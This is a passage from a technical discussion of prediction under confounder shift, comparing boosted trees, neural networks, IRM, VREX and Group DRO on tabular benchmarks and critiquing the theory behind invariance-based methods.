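They compared five methods on tabular data about topics such as hospital readmission, income and food stamps. Two methods, XGBoost (boosted trees) and a neural network, minimize ordinary prediction error. The other three are IRM; VREX, which penalizes differences in risk between environments; and Group DRO, which minimizes the largest risk across the training environments.

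| Method | Accuracy on familiar environments | Accuracy on new environments |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| VREX | 59.7% | 63.1% |

XGBoost's accuracy in new environments was 77.0% with all covariates and 69.9% with only those that clearly cause the outcome. Many of the extra covariates may carry information about the hidden confounder H. In a simulation, adding covariates that H affects also reduced the error.

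These results seriously challenge the practice of restricting a model to causal covariates or adopting an invariance penalty by default. However, they average over five random settings of each method's tuning parameters, which puts methods that are sensitive to those settings at a disadvantage. VREX predicted poorly even in familiar environments, so its weakness is not specific to shifts.

The theoretical argument is less convincing. Reddy and colleagues state that, under a shifting confounder, the information a prediction carries about Y equals the information X carries about Y within environments, minus whatever the prediction fails to use. A counterexample is a pair of equally large hospitals, where every patient in one has a hidden infection and nobody in the other does. The infection always causes a fever, and the outcome is poor whenever a patient has both. Fever then predicts the outcome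 perfectly across the two hospitals, which is one bit of information, but the formula gives zero because fever predicts nothing within each hospital.

Their estimates of how much the relation between X and Y changes are also doubtful. For seven of eight data sets, the estimates are close to 2, although a yes-or-no outcome can carry at most one bit of information.

Some kinds of invariance can also hold when the confounder shifts. Let H = Z + W, X = H + e and Y = X + H, where W and e are standard normal and Z, which shifts the confounder H, has standard deviation k. The causal slope of 1 has residual H and risk k² + 1. Slope 2 has residual −e and risk 1 at every k. Anchor regression with a large γ finds slope 2 because it requires only that the residual be unrelated to Z. The objection therefore applies to the causal function as a predictor, but not to residuals that are invariant to an observed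 Z.

If Z changes the strength of the confounding, or acts on H in a way that no function of X can offset, this solution no longer works. Predictions must then use information about the new environment. In a simulated example, Reddy and colleagues recover the correct slope by adding the mean and spread of X in each environment to a regression. The correction for a new hospital in the previous section used the same kind of information.

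This comparison included none of the instrument-based methods from the earlier sections, so it does not show how they would have ranked. It does suggest that any test of them should include well-tuned boosted trees trained on all available covariates.
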